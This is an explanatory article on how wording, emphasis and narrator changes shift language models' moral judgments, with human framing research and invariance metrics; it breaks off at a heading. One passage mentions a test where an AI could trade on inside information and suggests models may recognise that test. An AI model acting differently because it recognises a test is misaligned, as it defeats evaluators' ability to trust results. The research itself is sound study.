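# How Framing, Emphasis and Wording Shift the Moral Judgments of Language Models

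## What counts as changing the wording and not the facts

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next likely piece. Companies train these models further to follow requests, a step called instruction tuning, which produces systems like ChatGPT and Claude that will answer questions about right and wrong. People ask these systems about their quarrels with partners and employers, and some websites use them to decide which posts to remove. Researchers have therefore begun to ask whether the answers depend on what happened or on how somebody described it.

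The usual test describes one event in two ways. If a model condemns the act in one description and excuses it in the other, and both descriptions agree on everything that bears on how wrong the act was, then the wording changed the judgment. The second condition is hard to meet because rewording a description can easily change those facts too. Most of the experiments date from 2025 and 2026, and companies have since replaced many of the models, so each result holds for the models tested at that time.

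### How researchers obtain a judgment

The most direct way to get a moral judgment from a model is to ask for a number. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, asked four models to rate 30 short descriptions of behaviour from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). The prompt (the whole text the model receives) contained the instructions that human participants had read, some example ratings and the new cases. Any such number is called a harm rating here, whatever the scale. Harm ratings can register small shifts, but they cannot move past the ends of the scale. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rated the execution of surrendering soldiers at −4 in all ten repeats and nearly every other bad act below −3.5, so harsher wording could hardly have lowered those ratings.

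A forced choice allows only a fixed set of answers. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, limited each answer to a single token (a word or fragment of a word that the model handles as one unit), drew ten answers to each prompt and took the majority. For their two-option dilemmas, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, measured the probability that the model assigned to "A" and to "B". They then swapped the options and averaged the results, since a model may favour an option because of its position. Measuring probabilities can reveal shifts that leave the verdict unchanged, such as a drop from 90% to 60% in favour of an option.

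The third method lets the model reply freely. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, took posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. In one condition they submitted each post without instructions, and GPT-4.1-mini then sorted each reply into one of five verdicts: the narrator is at fault, the other party is, both are, nobody is, or the reply gives no verdict. This is closer to how people use chatbots, but the sorting introduces errors. On a check of 59 replies, two human annotators chose the same label 67.8% of the time, and GPT-4.1-mini matched one of them in 47.5% of cases and the other in 55.9%. Agreement was much higher on the coarser question of whether the reply blamed the narrator. The question form, which includes the verb, the answer labels, their order and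 the freedom to say something else, can also affect the result.

A model may also answer differently when given the identical text again. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software then draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often less likely tokens are drawn. At a fairly low temperature, van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran each unaltered dilemma three times. GPT-4.1 returned the same verdict all three times in 96.1% of cases, and DeepSeek V3 did so in 86.6%. The rate at which a model disagrees with itself on identical text is the noise floor. A single verdict that changes after a rewording is therefore weak evidence that the rewording had an effect, because the verdict might have changed anyway.

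### Salience, equivalence and emphasis

Salience is the prominence of a piece of information. In *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) use the word for the way a prompt makes selected information central to the response. They studied fact-checking and similar tasks rather than morality. In one experiment, they kept the claim and the candidate evidence the same but used one prompt to direct the model towards confirming evidence and another to direct it towards contradicting evidence.

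A salience transform rewrites a moral scenario to change which features stand out, while leaving the morally relevant facts as they were. Those are the facts that bear on how wrong or harmful the act is, such as who got hurt, how badly, and what the person intended. A model shows invariance if it gives the same judgment before and after the rewrite. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, apply the same idea to the step before judgment. If two prompts preserve the same morally relevant structure, a morally sensitive model should pick out substantially the same moral features in both. Whether invariance is always the right thing to demand is disputed, for people as well as for machines. *FramingQA* (2026) reserves "framing" for the manipulation and "framing effect" for the measured change, a useful distinction because even a heavy-handed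 reframing may have no effect.

Framing comes in two forms, equivalence framing and emphasis framing. *Semantic-based Unsupervised Framing Analysis (SUFA)* (2025) uses psychology's definition of equivalence framing, which is presenting the same alternatives in logically equivalent phrases, such as losses in one version and gains in the other. For example, anyone can verify by subtraction that "of 200 buyers, 2 fell ill" is equivalent to "of 200 buyers, 198 did not fall ill." Emphasis framing highlights some information about an event at the expense of the rest, and *SUFA* counts omitting relevant aspects as part of it. Experiments on moral judgment usually set a stricter rule, under which every relevant fact stays in the text and only its prominence changes. Someone has to read both texts to judge whether a rewrite follows this rule, because arithmetic can't confirm it.

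### One scenario in six versions

The following case, invented for illustration, concerns a manager who hides a safety defect.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Neutral | The manager of a heater factory read a test report showing that one model could leak carbon monoxide. He removed the report from the file and went on selling the heater. Two customers suffered carbon monoxide poisoning and spent a night in hospital. |
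| Softened | The manager of a heater factory read a test report showing that one model could release carbon monoxide. He withdrew the report from the file and kept the heater on the market. Two customers had carbon monoxide poisoning and stayed in hospital overnight. |
| Vivid | The manager of a heater factory turned the pages of a test report: one model could leak carbon monoxide. He pulled the report out of the file and kept the heaters going out of the door. Two customers breathed in the gas and lay poisoned in hospital beds all night. |
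| One value in the foreground | Anyone who buys a heater has to trust the factory to be open about its tests. The manager of one factory read a report showing that a model could leak carbon monoxide, removed it from the file and went on selling the heater. Two customers suffered carbon monoxide poisoning and spent a night in hospital. |
| Another narrator | I manage a heater factory. I read a test report showing that one model could leak carbon monoxide. I removed the report from the file and went on selling the heater. Two customers suffered carbon monoxide poisoning and spent a night in hospital. |
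| Irrelevant detail added | It was a mild Tuesday, and the factory canteen had a new menu. The manager read a test report showing that one heater could leak carbon monoxide. He removed the report from the file and went on selling the heater. Two customers suffered carbon monoxide poisoning and spent a night in hospital. |

The softened and vivid versions change the tone, and a single loaded word is often enough to do this. *The power of moral words* (2019), an experiment with people, labelled one option "steal" on a screen that also stated the payoffs, 50 cents for one player and nothing for the other. Hwang and colleagues had a model rewrite options vividly, as immediate action scenes with dynamic, present-tense verbs, and told it not to add events or consequences.

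Emphasizing one value, here honesty, changes what the reader attends to. Hwang and colleagues did this in two steps. They first had a model list viewpoints from which each option would look defensible and tie each viewpoint to one of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, such as security or benevolence. In a second prompt, they asked for a rewrite that uses that value to guide the reader's attention without naming it or recommending an option. Their time transform also changes what the reader attends to, by describing an option's consequences as near or distant.

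Changing the narrator changes who reports the events but not the events themselves. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva rewrote first-person posts as neutral third-person accounts of "the main person" and removed the forum's slang.

The canteen menu is a distractor, material with no moral bearing on the case. As distractors, Shaw and colleagues used short stories that human raters had scored as pleasant, neutral or unpleasant, such as stories about a picnic, getting ready for work or a foul smell. They discarded stories with a moral lesson. They also discarded extreme stories, since a death in the family might excuse someone from ordinary duties. When a story came directly before a dilemma, they put the word "Later" between the two. Kilov and colleagues added irrelevant details to the case itself and, in another condition, placed an unrelated chat history before it.

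Some manipulations do not fit this scheme well. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also inserted persuasion cues such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted", and they acknowledge that a model that changes its verdict may be responding sensibly to new evidence. Changing the form of the question leaves the scenario untouched. Plain paraphrase, which shifts no emphasis, serves mainly as a control. Hwang and colleagues paraphrased by translating the text into another language and back, which gives a baseline for how much any rewording changes a model's judgments.

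### When a new word brings in a new fact

Suppose the vivid version had begun "The greedy manager of a heater factory". The word "greedy" adds a motive. The neutral text gives no reason for what he did: he may have wanted the money, feared for his workers' jobs or thought the test was faulty. A model that rates the greedy manager more harshly has responded to a new fact about his motive, and it would be wrong to count this as a failure of invariance. A change of verb can also change the facts. If the softened version had said that he "left the report out of the file", a deliberate removal would have become something closer to an oversight.

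Some published test rewrites change the facts as well as the wording. Hwang and colleagues print three examples, each scored 20 out of 20 for quality. In the first, the original scenario is that sacrificing a child would certainly stop a disaster that might end civilisation. The rewrite calls the sacrifice the "singular, guaranteed path". Success was already guaranteed, but nothing in the original ruled out other ways to stop the disaster, and that matters a great deal to whether one may kill a child. Another rewrite changes a community's "immediate needs" to its "enduring needs", which are arguably different needs. In the third, a judge who "must stop immediately" becomes one who has already halted, so an obligation turns into a completed act. These examples don't prove that the benchmark as a whole is unsound, but they suggest that part of what it records as framing may be a response to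 changed content.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had two people audit 100 texts that a model had rewritten. Both found the core conflict intact in every text. One noted unintended changes in 19 texts and the other in 8, but they agreed on whether a text had such changes in only 75 cases, which means they both flagged the same text just once. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva describe the disagreements as minor artefacts, such as a shift in tone, but some of the other experiments set out to test the effect of tone. They also warn that a change of viewpoint can alter how visible a person's intention is, or how close the reader feels to the people involved.

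Auditing hundreds of thousands of texts this way by hand is impractical, so Hwang and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini score every rewrite from 1 to 5 on four criteria: whether it preserved the facts, whether the framing was noticeable, whether it avoided open advocacy and whether it read naturally. A rewrite needed at least a 3 for the facts to pass, which allows one or two peripheral details to be added or dropped. The average score for the facts was 4.44 for the value rewrites and about 4.9 for the other two kinds. Three human annotators also scored a sample. Their ranking of the texts matched the model's least well on preservation of facts, with a correlation of 0.62, compared with 0.75 to 0.81 on the other criteria. The model's instructions also classed shifts in temporal distance as framing rather than factual change, so "enduring needs" probably would not have lowered a rewrite's score.

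Kilov and colleagues used an automatic filter and human review to check that the details they added were irrelevant. They accepted a rewrite only if the proportion of morally loaded words, counted using a dictionary of such words, had fallen. Two experts then read 30 of the cases and agreed almost completely that the additions were irrelevant. A word count is easy to run and repeat, but it would not detect a new motive expressed in ordinary words.

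### Moving when it should not, and staying when it should move

A model can err by changing its judgment when the facts have not changed, or by keeping the same judgment when a relevant fact has changed. Tests that only reword a case cannot detect the second error, so a sensitivity check alters a relevant fact and tests whether the judgment changes.

Schröder and colleagues tried to change the meaning of each item as much as possible while altering as little text as possible. In one item a person cuts off an elder's beard "to shame him", and in the altered item "to shave him". The average human rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's went from −3.90 to −3.82. When "wrongfully" became "rightfully" in an item about a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners, the average human rating fell from 2.60 to −1.35, and GPT-4o-mini's from 3.86 to 3.81. Over all 30 pairs, the average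 shift was 2.20 points for people, 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini, 1.18 for Llama 3.1 70B, and 1.25 for Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained on data from psychology experiments. Several of the altered items are bizarre, including one about removing pepperoni pizza from a corpse, and a model might take "shave" for a misprint, though the instructions stated that odd wording was not an error. These models are also old now. Other early models did respond to relevant changes. *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024) found that GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 gave permissibility ratings that correlated with people's across scenarios that varied whether a harm was a means or a side effect, and whether it was avoidable.

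GPT-4o-mini would look stable in a test that only reworded the beard story. Kilov and colleagues point out that, under their own method, a model that answered every case with the same generic template would score as perfectly invariant despite having no moral sensitivity. They also require a stress test to be strong enough to plausibly affect a model, since stability under a trivial change means little. Even stability under a strong test can be hard to interpret. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) varied the names, formatting, tools and wording of a published scenario in which an AI system can trade on inside information. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B never broke the rule in 27,000 trials. They may have recognised insider trading under every description, or their training may have taught them to recognise this well-known test.

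## Framing in human moral judgment, and whether invariance is the right standard

Psychologists studied framing in people decades before anyone tested language models for it, and some of the model experiments reuse their scenarios. The human results show roughly how far a change of wording can shift a judgment. They also started a continuing dispute about whether a good judge would be unaffected by such changes.

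### Experiments with people

The best-known case is the disease problem from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), in which university students imagined an outbreak expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a programme with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, and 72% took the certain option. Another 155 students chose between the same programmes described in terms of deaths, so that 400 people would die under the first, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% of them took the certain option.

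Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal by the way people value gains and losses. People measure an outcome from a reference point, and each further life saved or lost counts for a little less than the one before. Saving 200 people therefore seems more than a third as good as saving 600, so people prefer the certain rescue to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. But 400 deaths also seem more than two-thirds as bad as 600, so people prefer a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths to the certain loss of 400. The wording sets the reference point, because people compare the number "saved" with everyone dying and the number who "die" with everyone living.

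Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, used dilemmas such as the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one. Half the participants read that throwing the switch would result in the death of the one person, and the other half read that it would result in the five being saved. On a scale from −5 (strongly disagree) to +5 (strongly agree), average agreement with throwing the switch was −0.78 in the "kill" wording and +0.65 in the "save" wording. Both groups had the same information, since the opening story told them about all six people. But the two wordings mention different consequences of the same act, so this is emphasis framing, whereas the disease problem is equivalence framing.

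In a second study, Petrinovich and O'Neill changed the order of the dilemmas. Order affected the answers in a series based on a single kind of dilemma, but had no major effect in two other series. They concluded that framing effects "were not always large nor did they always appear".

Framing also affects judgments of bribery and fraud, which are closer to most people's lives than trolleys and epidemics. *Euphemism as a powerful framing device that influences moral judgments* (2024) reports experiments on both, with 3,081 participants in total. Euphemistic labels made the wrongdoing seem less severe than plain labels, and people were less inclined to punish it as a result. When the experimenters openly recast the euphemism in plain terms, the difference shrank but did not disappear.

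The adjective in a moral question can affect people's judgments as much as the wording of the case. In *Wording effects in moral judgments*, online participants judged 15 short cases using one of four adjectives. They were more willing to call an act "wrong" or "inappropriate" than "forbidden" or "blameworthy". This is hardly a mistake, since a person can do something wrong and have a good excuse. Two experiments that use different adjectives may therefore get different answers about the same act without either group of participants being inconsistent.

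### How large the effect is

In *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) pooled 146 experiments from 109 articles, with 49,564 participants. Each experiment described the same options by their good outcomes in one version and their bad outcomes in the other. They measured the effect with Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the spread of the answers. When separate groups read the two versions, d averaged 0.50. In a choice between two options, this means roughly 60% of people choose an option in one frame and 40% in the other. The effect in the original disease problem was more than twice as large.

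The true average is probably smaller. Small experiments reported larger effects than big ones, and many results lay at the conventional threshold for statistical significance. McDonald and colleagues suspect that journals rejected weaker results or that researchers adjusted their analyses until they reached significance. They applied a standard correction that estimates how many studies are missing and adds them back. This added 93 effects and cut the average to 0.22, or about 55% against 45%. That figure depends on a guess about unpublished work, but its confidence interval, from 0.16 to 0.28, excludes zero.

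The pool of effects is also less varied than its size suggests. Of the 243 effects that McDonald and colleagues sorted by scenario, 116 came from the original disease problem, 91 from modified versions (such as those with different numbers of people or another catastrophe), and 36 from anything else. Only 25 effects involved no risk to human life, and their average of 0.43 did not differ significantly from the 0.51 for life-and-death cases. The selection is also odd, because the meta-analysis left out studies that ask for a choice or a preference instead of a moral judgment, yet participants in the original disease problem say which programme they favour. The meta-analysis is good evidence that "lives saved" and "lives lost" produce different answers, but it offers little help in predicting the effect of a loaded verb or a vivid detail.

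Other studies keep the story the same but present it in a foreign language. In *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2021) pooled 46 samples with 9,672 participants. People reading in a foreign language were slightly more inclined to favour the option with the better total outcome, with an average effect of 0.23 on a scale much like Cohen's d. The effect was 0.32 in "personal" dilemmas, where the agent typically harms someone directly. Zhu and colleagues found no reliable effect on judgments of everyday conduct. Together with the euphemism experiments, this suggests that only some changes of presentation affect judgments of ordinary wrongs, so a result from trolley cases may not apply to them.

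### Do framing effects make moral intuitions unreliable?

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong used this evidence against moral intuitionism, the view that people can be justified in holding some moral beliefs without inferring them from anything else. By an intuition he means a strong moral belief that a person forms immediately, without reasoning towards it. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, sets out his argument, which in paraphrase runs as follows:

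1. If people form moral intuitions in circumstances that make those intuitions unreliable, and ought to know this, then the intuitions need support from inference before anyone is justified in holding them.
2. If framing affects moral intuitions, they are unreliable in those circumstances.
3. Framing affects moral intuitions in many circumstances.
4. People ought to know that it does.
5. So in those circumstances moral intuitions are not justified without support from inference.

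The second step relies on consistency. The wording of a case doesn't affect whether turning the trolley is wrong, so a person who would call it wrong in one wording and right in the other must be mistaken in one of them, even if nobody knows which.

Demaree-Cotton accepts the first step but disputes the second. People rely on all their faculties, including eyesight, even though these sometimes err, so what matters is how likely it is that a given judgment depended on the frame, meaning that the person would have judged differently if the frame alone had changed. In one experiment, participants rated a car seller's lie about a defect when the buyer was a stranger, an acquaintance or a friend. When the stranger came first, 88% rated lying to the friend as worse than lying to the stranger, compared with 66% when the friend came first. From this 22-point difference, she infers that 22% of people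 would have judged differently in the other order and 78% would not.

Across 30 statistically significant framing effects, an average of 80% of people would have made the same judgment under either framing. Demaree-Cotton thinks this probably makes moral intuitions reliable enough to count as justified until someone gives a reason to doubt them. Sinnott-Armstrong's own example of a clearly unjustified belief had a 45% chance of being false.

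Her 80% is little evidence about wording, however, because in 26 of the 30 effects the experimenters changed the order in which people read the cases. In the other four, they compared "you" with a named person, such as "Jim" or "John". She left out the disease problem and Petrinovich and O'Neill's trolley cases because participants had to choose or say what they would do, and a person can prefer an option without judging it morally right.

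The subtraction also gives only the minimum number of people whose judgment changed. Suppose that, out of 100 people, a new frame moves 30 from "wrong" to "right" and 10 from "right" to "wrong". The totals differ by 20, but 40 people have changed their judgment. In one experiment in her table, about a man who can save a group of captives by shooting one of them, the frame moved two groups in opposite directions. Among people without philosophical training, 19% said that "you" would be obliged to shoot and 53% said that "Jim" would be. Among philosophers, 36% said so of "you" and 9% of "Jim". Averaging the philosophers with the others would hide much of the effect. McDonald and colleagues make the related objection that a difference between groups does not give the chance that the frame determined a randomly chosen person's judgment, and that it conceals how much people vary.

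Researchers can count how many people change their minds by showing each person both versions, though participants may remember their first answer and stick to it. McDonald and colleagues found 19 articles that used this design, with an average effect of d = 0.67. The formula for d is different when each person sees only one version, so this does not mean that people shift more when they see both. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, tested four types of framing on the same people and concluded that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments. Such tests are easier to run on a language model, because an experimenter can submit each version in a fresh session, where the model has no access to its earlier answer, and count the reversals.

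Demaree-Cotton also argues that the published experiments overstate the problem, because they use strange dilemmas that few people have firm views about. Some of her data support this. In one experiment, 94% of participants found it acceptable to divert the trolley when they read that case first, and 78% when they had first read about pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. Their view of pushing the man barely changed, with 46% finding it acceptable in one order and 48% in the other. But the euphemism experiments count against a general version of her claim, because bribery and fraud are familiar wrongs and a softer label still made people more lenient.

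The two sides roughly agree on the size of the effect but disagree about how much error is too much. Demaree-Cotton's average difference of 20 points is equivalent to a d of about 0.50, and the corrected d of 0.22 is smaller. McDonald and colleagues, who include Sinnott-Armstrong, reply that the tolerable amount of error depends on the stakes, and that moral mistakes can break up families and friendships. Demaree-Cotton herself worries that a real case may carry several frames at once. If each of three frames had an independent 20% chance of determining the judgment, only 51% of judgments would be unaffected. When she wrote, nobody had tested whether frames combine in this way.

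Counting verdicts also misses changes of degree. Andow, in *Reliable but not home free?*, argues that even if people's verdicts are fairly stable, framing can change how strongly they hold them, and that this alone is a problem for moral philosophers who rely on intuitions. Such changes matter for harm ratings too. A bribe rated "very serious" under one wording and "rather serious" under another is judged wrong both times, but the person who decides the punishment may treat it differently.

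### What a choice of words can tell a listener

The argument so far assumes that a reader has no good reason to respond to the frame. The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie challenged this assumption in 2006. They argued that two logically equivalent phrases can give a listener different information, because speakers do not choose between them at random. People are more likely to call a glass "half empty" after watching it drain than after watching it fill, so a listener who hears "half empty" can sensibly infer that the glass used to be fuller.

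Suppose that surgeons who favour an operation tell patients "90 out of 100 survive" 80% of the time and "10 out of 100 die" the rest of the time. Surgeons who have doubts mention survival only 40% of the time. A patient who initially thinks the surgeon is equally likely to favour the operation or have doubts, and then hears about survival, should raise the probability that the surgeon is in favour from one half to two-thirds, or 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4). It is reasonable for the patient to respond to the frame in this case, because it is evidence of the surgeon's opinion.

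Now suppose an experimenter tosses a coin to decide which sentence the patient reads. Each sentence has a 50% chance of appearing whatever the surgeon thinks, so the probability should stay at one half. In a framing experiment with random assignment, the frame likewise carries no information about the case, although participants usually don't know that. They may apply a habit that serves them well in conversation, in which case they have reasoned sensibly from a misleading cue. This answers the charge of irrationality, but not Sinnott-Armstrong's objection that people end up with different judgments of the same case. McDonald and colleagues similarly reply that whether two frames convey the same information has to be settled case by case, and that where they do, the effect still shows unreliability.

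The information a frame could convey also varies between experiments. In the disease problem, the text gives the expected death toll and describes the figures as exact scientific estimates, so readers have little left to infer. A reader might still take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. The first programme would then be better than its literal description and the second worse, and the reversal would make sense. A reader might also infer that the writer recommends one of the programmes, though it is unclear why an anonymous writer's preference should settle a question of life and death.

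Sher and McKenzie's argument fits the euphemism results less well. A label such as "consulting fee" may leave a reader unsure whether any bribery took place, which makes leniency reasonable. This could explain why the effect shrank when the experimenters supplied the plain term, but it does not easily explain why some of the effect remained. If the soft label came from the wrongdoer, it might even suggest that they had something to hide, and a listener who drew information from the choice of words would have reason to judge them more harshly.

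Demaree-Cotton's doubts about "you" and "Jim" are also relevant here. Readers know a good deal about their own motives, abilities and likely remorse, and nothing about Jim's. Switching between "you" and "Jim" may therefore change the morally relevant facts readers have in mind, even though the text states the same ones. Rewriting a first-person post in the third person raises a similar problem, because readers can reasonably allow for what people leave out of their own stories.

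Language models learn from text by people who chose their words for reasons, so a model that treats "slashed" as a sign of a more violent act than "cut" may have picked up a real regularity. In most experiments, though, a researcher or another model picked the wording to fit a design, so the regularity no longer holds. To separate a reasonable inference about the speaker from a mere effect of wording, researchers can tell the participant or the model that a coin toss decided the wording. If the judgment still shifts, information about the speaker cannot justify the shift.

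### Which version is right

Tversky and Kahneman compared frames to viewpoints on a landscape, where the observer's position should not change which of two mountains looks taller. The comparison assumes that one mountain is taller, but in the disease problem both programmes save 200 people on average. Someone who finds them equally acceptable must still pick one, and can pick the other next time without contradicting any moral belief. The swing from 72% to 22% shows that the wording influenced the choice, but not that anyone held a false moral belief. The same goes for a model forced to answer "A" or "B" in an evenly balanced dilemma. A reversal is stronger evidence of error when the question is whether an act is permissible, because an act cannot be both permissible and impermissible in the same circumstances.

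The psychologist Daniel Kahneman later took a more radical view, quoted in the lecture slides *Framing Effects and Mikhail's Linguistic Analogy*. He wrote that in some cases there is no underlying preference for the frame to distort, and "our moral intuitions are about descriptions, not about substance". The slides contrast this with evidence from Alex Wiegmann and Michael Waldmann that order effects arise when one case draws attention to part of the causal structure of the next. If so, people who change their answer are responding to something in the case itself that the earlier case helped them see.

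Vivid wording can be defended in the same way. A reader can take in the words "two customers suffered carbon monoxide poisoning" without thinking much about what happened to them. A description of two people struggling for breath may make the reader take the harm seriously for the first time, and the harsher rating that follows would be a correction. But the harsher rating could also be an exaggeration, since a skilled writer can make a scratched car sound tragic. A vivid account of one person's suffering may also draw attention away from someone else whose suffering gets a single flat sentence.

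The pattern of rating shifts, though not their size, may indicate whether vivid wording corrects neglect of a harm or exaggerates it. If it corrects neglect, it should raise ratings mainly when the harm is grave and easy to overlook in the neutral text, and it should affect readers less if they have already had to list everyone affected and how badly. If vivid wording raises the rating of a trivial harm just as much, or if the rating depends on which of two victims gets the vivid sentence, exaggeration is the better explanation.

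Invariance doesn't determine which answer a model should keep. With euphemisms, there is a fair case for the plain wording, because it names the act that the euphemism obscures. Training a model to judge every bribe as mildly as a "consulting fee" would make it consistent but worse. In Petrinovich and O'Neill's trolley case, neither wording is better, since "kill" emphasizes the one person and "save" emphasizes the five. A description that gives both consequences equal prominence would be a better reference point, though people might still disagree about what to do. For this reason, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, want researchers to assess whether a model's judgments are reasonable as well as consistent.

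## How invariance is measured

A model rarely gives exactly the same answers to two versions of a case, even when the new wording has no effect on it. Researchers therefore measure how much the answers change between versions and compare this with how much they would change without the rewording. They use several measures because each one discards some information about the answers.

Take the manager who hid the test report, and suppose a model rates the harm he did from 0 (none) to 10 (extreme). An experimenter submits four versions of the story five times each, always in a fresh session, and treats an average above 6.5 as the verdict "seriously harmful". The model might return these invented ratings:

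| Version | Five ratings | Average | Displacement | Seriously harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7, 7, 6, 7, 8 | 7.0 | | Yes |
| Paraphrase | 7, 8, 7, 7, 7 | 7.2 | +0.2 | Yes |
| Softened | 5, 6, 5, 5, 6 | 5.4 | −1.6 | No |
| Vivid | 8, 8, 9, 8, 8 | 8.2 | +1.2 | Yes |

### Displacement

The displacement is the average rating after a transform minus the average rating before it:

D = average after − average before

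On this scale, a negative displacement means that the model became more lenient. To summarise several displacements, an experimenter can average them as they stand or drop the minus signs first:

signed mean = (D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₙ) / n

absolute mean = (|D₁| + |D₂| + … + |Dₙ|) / n

For the softened and vivid versions, the signed mean is (−1.6 + 1.2) / 2 = −0.2, and the absolute mean is (1.6 + 1.2) / 2 = 1.4. The two shifts nearly cancel in the signed mean, so someone who saw only that number would conclude that wording hardly matters to this model. The signed mean is more useful when all the transforms are of one kind. For example, it can show whether softening makes the model more lenient overall, though it still doesn't reveal any scenarios where the judgment shifted the other way.

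The absolute mean has the opposite weakness, since random variation can't cancel out. If the spread of the five original ratings is typical, two sets of five runs on the identical text would differ by about 0.36 points on average, which is more than the paraphrase moved the rating. A benchmark could therefore report an absolute mean of 0.3 for a model whose ratings don't depend on wording. Taking 20 runs of each version instead of five would halve this random difference.

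### Flips and the decision boundary

The flip rate is the share of cases in which the verdict changes:

flip rate = number of cases with a changed verdict / number of cases

In the example, one of the three transforms flips the verdict, but this depends on the cut-off. If the cut-off were 7.1 instead of 6.5, the original would fall just below it. The paraphrase and the vivid version would then flip the verdict, and the softened version would not, even though it has the largest displacement.

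The decision boundary is the point at which the verdict changes. A small change in rating can flip the verdict on a case near the boundary, whereas a case rated 9.5 would have to fall by three points to reach a cut-off of 6.5. In a forced choice between two options, the boundary is 50%, so the verdict flips if support for an option drops from 52% to 48%, but not if it drops from 95% to 60%.

To test whether flips gather among cases on which a model is undecided, van Nuenen and Sachdeva needed a measure of indecision. They used normalized entropy. If pₖ is the share of answers that fall in category k, and there are K categories, then

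normalized entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p_K log p_K) / log K

The normalized entropy of a model's verdicts is 0 if the model always returns the same verdict and 1 if it spreads its answers evenly over all the categories. In one study, each model judged 200 unaltered Reddit posts 15 times each, choosing from five verdicts. A post that received one verdict 12 times and another three times would score 0.31. The average was 0.043 for GPT-4.1, 0.055 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 0.093 for Qwen2.5 72B and 0.157 for DeepSeek V3.

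They calculated entropy from runs 2 to 15 and counted flips against the verdict in run 1. This kept a single stray answer from both raising the entropy and producing flips, which could have inflated the correlation between them. That correlation ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek V3, although the abstract gives a higher range of 0.37 to 0.71. In their fitted model, the verdict on a post with an entropy of about 0.05 had a 15% to 25% chance of flipping under a rewrite, compared with 35% to 55% at an entropy of 0.4.

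Entropy describes the spread of answers to a single version, so it cannot measure invariance. In the invented example, the paraphrase and the vivid version both have an entropy of 0.21, but their averages differ by a full point.

The L1 distance compares the answers to two versions directly. It adds up the change in the share of every possible answer:

L1 = |p₁ before − p₁ after| + |p₂ before − p₂ after| + …

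L1 runs from 0, when the two sets of shares are identical, to 2, when they have no answer in common. With only two options, it is twice the change in the probability of either one. Hwang and colleagues call a shift large if L1 is at least 0.3, which for two options means a change of at least 15 percentage points. A verdict that flips with a smaller shift must have started within 15 points of an even split.

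Such near ties are common in some models. When Hwang and colleagues merely paraphrased the scenarios, Llama 3.1 8B changed 18.0% of its verdicts and Mistral 7B changed 21.4%. Flips with a small shift made up 14.1% of all cases for Llama but only 4.3% for Mistral, so most of Llama's flips started from near indecision, while most of Mistral's involved large shifts.

L1 does not depend on the order of the ratings. In the example, the softened and vivid ratings are both 1.6 from the original ratings, although one set is lower and the other higher. If every answer moved from 7 to 8, L1 would be 2, its maximum, just as it would if every answer moved from 7 to 0. This doesn't matter when the model can only answer "A" or "B", but for harm ratings the displacement is more informative.

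Because flips depend on how close the cases are to the boundary, flip rates from different sets of cases are hard to compare. A small shift in a model's judgments will produce many flips on a benchmark of evenly balanced dilemmas, but the same shift in the same model may produce almost none on a set of obvious wrongs. A high flip rate on dilemmas may also reflect the answer format. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, had people code a sample of responses to moral dilemmas. The coding confirmed that the models' positions changed with the framing, but a simple agree-or-disagree measure overstated the change. When a language model did the coding instead, it classified responses that took no side as one verdict or the other, which can make a move from "agree" to "it depends" look like a complete reversal.

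### Agreement beyond chance

The share of unchanged verdicts can look impressive when a model gives nearly everything the same verdict. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that would arise by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two sets of verdicts would match if each set kept its overall proportions but its verdicts were assigned to cases at random. The pairs of models that van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared agreed on 63.4% to 77.3% of the posts, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.32 to 0.62. More than half of all verdicts blamed the other party, so any two models would often have agreed by chance.

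Kappa can also mislead in the other direction. Suppose a model condemns 90 acts out of 100 before and after a rewording, but changes ten of its verdicts. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.44. A second model condemns 50 of the acts each time and also changes ten verdicts. Its chance agreement is 0.50 and its kappa is 0.80. The two models were equally consistent, and the difference in kappa comes entirely from how often they condemn.

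It therefore helps to see both figures. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) report kappa beside raw agreement in *JudgeSense*. They tested 25 models that grade text written by other models. Such grading is not a moral task, but they too had to separate the effect of wording from noise.

### The noise floor and the paraphrase baseline

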